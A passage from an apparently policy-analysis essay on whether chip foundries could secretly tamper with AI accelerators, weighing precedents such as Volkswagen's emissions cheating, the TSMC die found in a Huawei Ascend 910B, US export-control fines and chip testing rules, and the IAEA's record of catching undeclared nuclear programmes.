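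A foundry that hides a Trojan behind a secret trigger is acting much as Volkswagen did, building a product to pass a test it knows in advance. The Volkswagen case suggests that a huge potential penalty does little to deter decision-makers who believe the test can't catch them. Volkswagen also held regulators off with innocent explanations for 16 months. The delay ended when regulators made a threat they could carry out at once and with little burden on themselves. A chip authority could similarly threaten to stop clearing new production lots until the foundry explains an undeclared change.

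The case is one-sided evidence about deterrence in general. Several other carmakers later paid settlements over similar allegations, but nobody can count the carmakers that considered such software and decided against it because of the fines.

### A Huawei accelerator with TSMC silicon inside

The closest precedent involving AI chips also began when someone opened a single product. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). US export rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC told the US and Taiwanese governments in October 2024 that a chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted company, according to its annual report, as summarised by Taipei Times (2025).

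The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Citing unnamed Reuters sources, Cao (2025) reports in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that the die TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's accelerator. TechSpot, citing the same sources, reports that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery.

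This case involved an alleged breach of export rules, not altered circuitry, and TSMC apparently made exactly what its customer ordered. The laboratory only had to recognise whose die it was, which is far easier than finding a few changed cells among billions of transistors. Outside estimates put the number of these dies at two to three million, so almost any Ascend 910B would probably have sufficed as a sample.

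Still, two features of the case are encouraging for sampling. TechInsights dismantles products to sell its findings, so foundries already face some inspection that they can't control and that no treaty set up. And one physical chip was enough to start a government investigation of the world's most important foundry, although the dies had reached their destination long before then.

### What the penalties amount to

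Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. No penalty appears to have become public by early December 2026, more than two years after the discovery. US export law allows fines of up to twice the value of the forbidden transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply sales of at least $500 million.

Companies that settled paid much less than the maximum. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of hard disk drives to Huawei. Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, reports that the German company sold controlled goods and software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024.

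Suppose a company keeps its profit from the forbidden sales and loses nothing except the fine. Breaking the rules then stops paying only if the chance of detection is greater than the profit divided by the fine:

| Fine | Fine as a share of sales | Detection needed if profit is 20% of sales | Detection needed if profit is 50% of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 27% | 73% | No chance is high enough |
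| Bosch | 50% | 40% | 100% |
| Legal maximum | 200% | 10% | 25% |

The profit margins are assumptions, and the table leaves out legal fees, lost customers and damaged reputations, which may cost more than the fine. Companies that break export rules through carelessness don't make this calculation. Still, a foundry using these cases to predict its own punishment would expect a penalty well below the legal maximum, and would expect it to take years to arrive.

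The US government issued new rules faster than it issued fines. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 it began presuming that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list or the foundry can show otherwise. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These rules make foundries check their customers but don't help customers check the foundry.

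### What laboratories test before chips go to China

Since January 2026, the United States has required independent testing of some AI chips exported to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, subject to approval of each application. Before export, a laboratory must review every shipment and certify that the chips match the exporter's description. The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses instead of every chip.

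The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no stake in the sale apart from its fee. It has to confirm four figures in particular:

- total processing performance;
- the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory;
- the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips;
- the amount of memory in the package.

All four must be at or below the values in the licence application, because the rule is meant to stop exporters from shipping chips more powerful than the government approved. A chip with a hidden exception in its secure boot would have the same four figures as an untampered one and would pass. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the testing would verify "performance and security", but the rule describes no security test for the chip and does not require comparing its circuitry with a design. The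 rule's security requirements concern the buyer's premises and customers.

The rule also sets no minimum sample size, and it lets the exporter choose the laboratory, much like the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of what exporters certify. But Gujarat's regulator could also disqualify auditors, and 29% of audits there still showed a false pass. Assigning laboratories at random and repeating a fixed share of tests would add little cost, particularly since performance tests leave the chip working.

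Even so, the rule is a useful precedent because exporters have accepted in principle that an outside laboratory picks chips from each shipment and that nothing leaves the country until the laboratory has signed. An authority that wanted to inspect circuitry could also require delayering at that point, though the wait would be much longer.

### What nuclear inspectors caught and what they missed

The IAEA has the longest record of inspecting states. Its routine sampling covers only nuclear material that a state has declared. Finding undeclared plants is a separate task, and for a long time the IAEA was much worse at it.

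Baker reviewed the record and found no known major failure of the strongest version of the system, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Its weaker predecessor repeatedly missed undeclared sites, although other countries discovered the weapons programmes behind them, or the states gave them up, before any had produced a bomb. The best-known cases are these:

| State | What it had not declared | What brought it to light |
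|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A large uranium enrichment programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly | Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave inspectors far wider powers |
| North Korea | Repeated separation of plutonium | IAEA analysis of samples in 1992, then American satellite images |
| Iran | An enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak | An exile group's announcement in 2002 |
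| Libya | A centrifuge programme | Western intelligence and the seizure of a cargo of parts in 2003 |
| Syria | A building that the IAEA later judged very likely to be a reactor | Foreign intelligence, before Israel bombed it in 2007 |

North Korea is the only case in which the inspectors' own measurements gave the first clear sign of undeclared activity. The government said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but traces in the samples pointed to several separations over about three years. North Korea had apparently not expected the laboratories to be able to detect this, which supports keeping some inspection methods secret. But detection didn't lead to a punishment that changed its mind. It refused further access, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

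Routine sampling is not publicly known to have caught any state that had removed a bomb's worth of declared material. Inspections may have deterred every state that considered it, or very few may have considered it, since most countries don't want nuclear weapons. The explanation that best fits the table is that the governments that did want them built secret plants because inspectors were watching the declared ones. If so, sampling worked as a deterrent by making it too risky to take the easy route of diverting declared material, but it didn't stop those governments from pursuing weapons.

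A foundry that feared sampling might similarly leave tampered chips off the list or make them elsewhere. Sampling would be worth having if that were much harder than tampering with listed chips. It probably would be at the leading edge, because a modern chip factory needs machines from a handful of suppliers who know where they delivered them. A centrifuge hall, by contrast, can be built under a mountain and run on smuggled equipment.

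Iraq also shows a limit of routine checks. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash programme to make a bomb from enriched research-reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. The inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel on a later visit, but Iraq planned to have a weapon soon and was already facing a war. American bombing stopped the work in early 1991.

Some evidence suggests that better inspection changes behaviour. Months after South Korea came under stricter IAEA inspection rules in 2004, it told the agency that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. It probably expected inspectors to find the traces. One confession about a laboratory experiment is weak evidence, but it is the kind of behaviour that stricter inspection is meant to encourage.

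The good record of the strongest systems is also weak evidence. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, which include those for arms-limitation treaties and test bans, and says the systems detected all of them. If there were three, a system that caught only 37% of attempts would have a 5% chance of catching all three. The count omits attempts that nobody noticed and plans that governments dropped for fear of inspection.

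The record shows fairly clearly that inspection regimes depended heavily on information from outside the inspections. The IAEA receives tips from national intelligence agencies and has gained broader rights to follow them up. For AI, Baker and colleagues likewise list intelligence work, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as separate layers of verification, but call their effectiveness unclear.

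Baker also notes that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one. Inspectors checked research reactors before they checked all of a country's nuclear facilities, and Iraq's near success in building a nuclear weapon persuaded governments to give them more power. Chip inspectors might likewise start with guarantee processors and ask for access to whole accelerators later. The drawback is that governments strengthened the nuclear rules only after a serious failure.

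### Has a foundry ever altered a customer's circuitry?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry secretly changing the circuitry of a customer's chip. The documented cases of hardware sabotage happened at other points in the supply chain.

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, sold weakened devices to governments around the world for decades while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. In that case, the company that designed the machines also sabotaged them. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment in transit, added implants and sent it on to the buyer. Sampling at the factory would have missed this tampering because it happened after the equipment had left.

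In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon. Israel had arranged for them to be made with explosives hidden in the batteries and sold to Hezbollah. According to Reuters, Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners when they arrived and noticed nothing. Scanning every pager would have given the same result. The pagers were assembled products, not chips, but the case shows that a state will tamper with thousands of manufactured devices to reach one buyer, and that it will consider the buyer's tests beforehand.

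Other reports have not held up as evidence against foundries. In 2012 researchers in Britain found a backdoor in a chip sold for military use. Some newspapers blamed Chinese manufacturing, but the backdoor was part of the original design. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards.

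The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of how often foundries tamper, because hardly anyone is in a position to detect tampering. Commercial laboratories such as TechInsights routinely open chips, but they usually don't have the layout, and they are trying to identify the manufacturer or process, or to find a copied invention. Military laboratories look for bad workmanship, and the Bochum researchers were looking for changes they had made themselves.

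No case of a foundry tampering with chips has come to light. Foundries' fear of losing customers may well be the reason, but the public record would look the same if a foundry had tampered only on its government's orders, in a few lots for one buyer.
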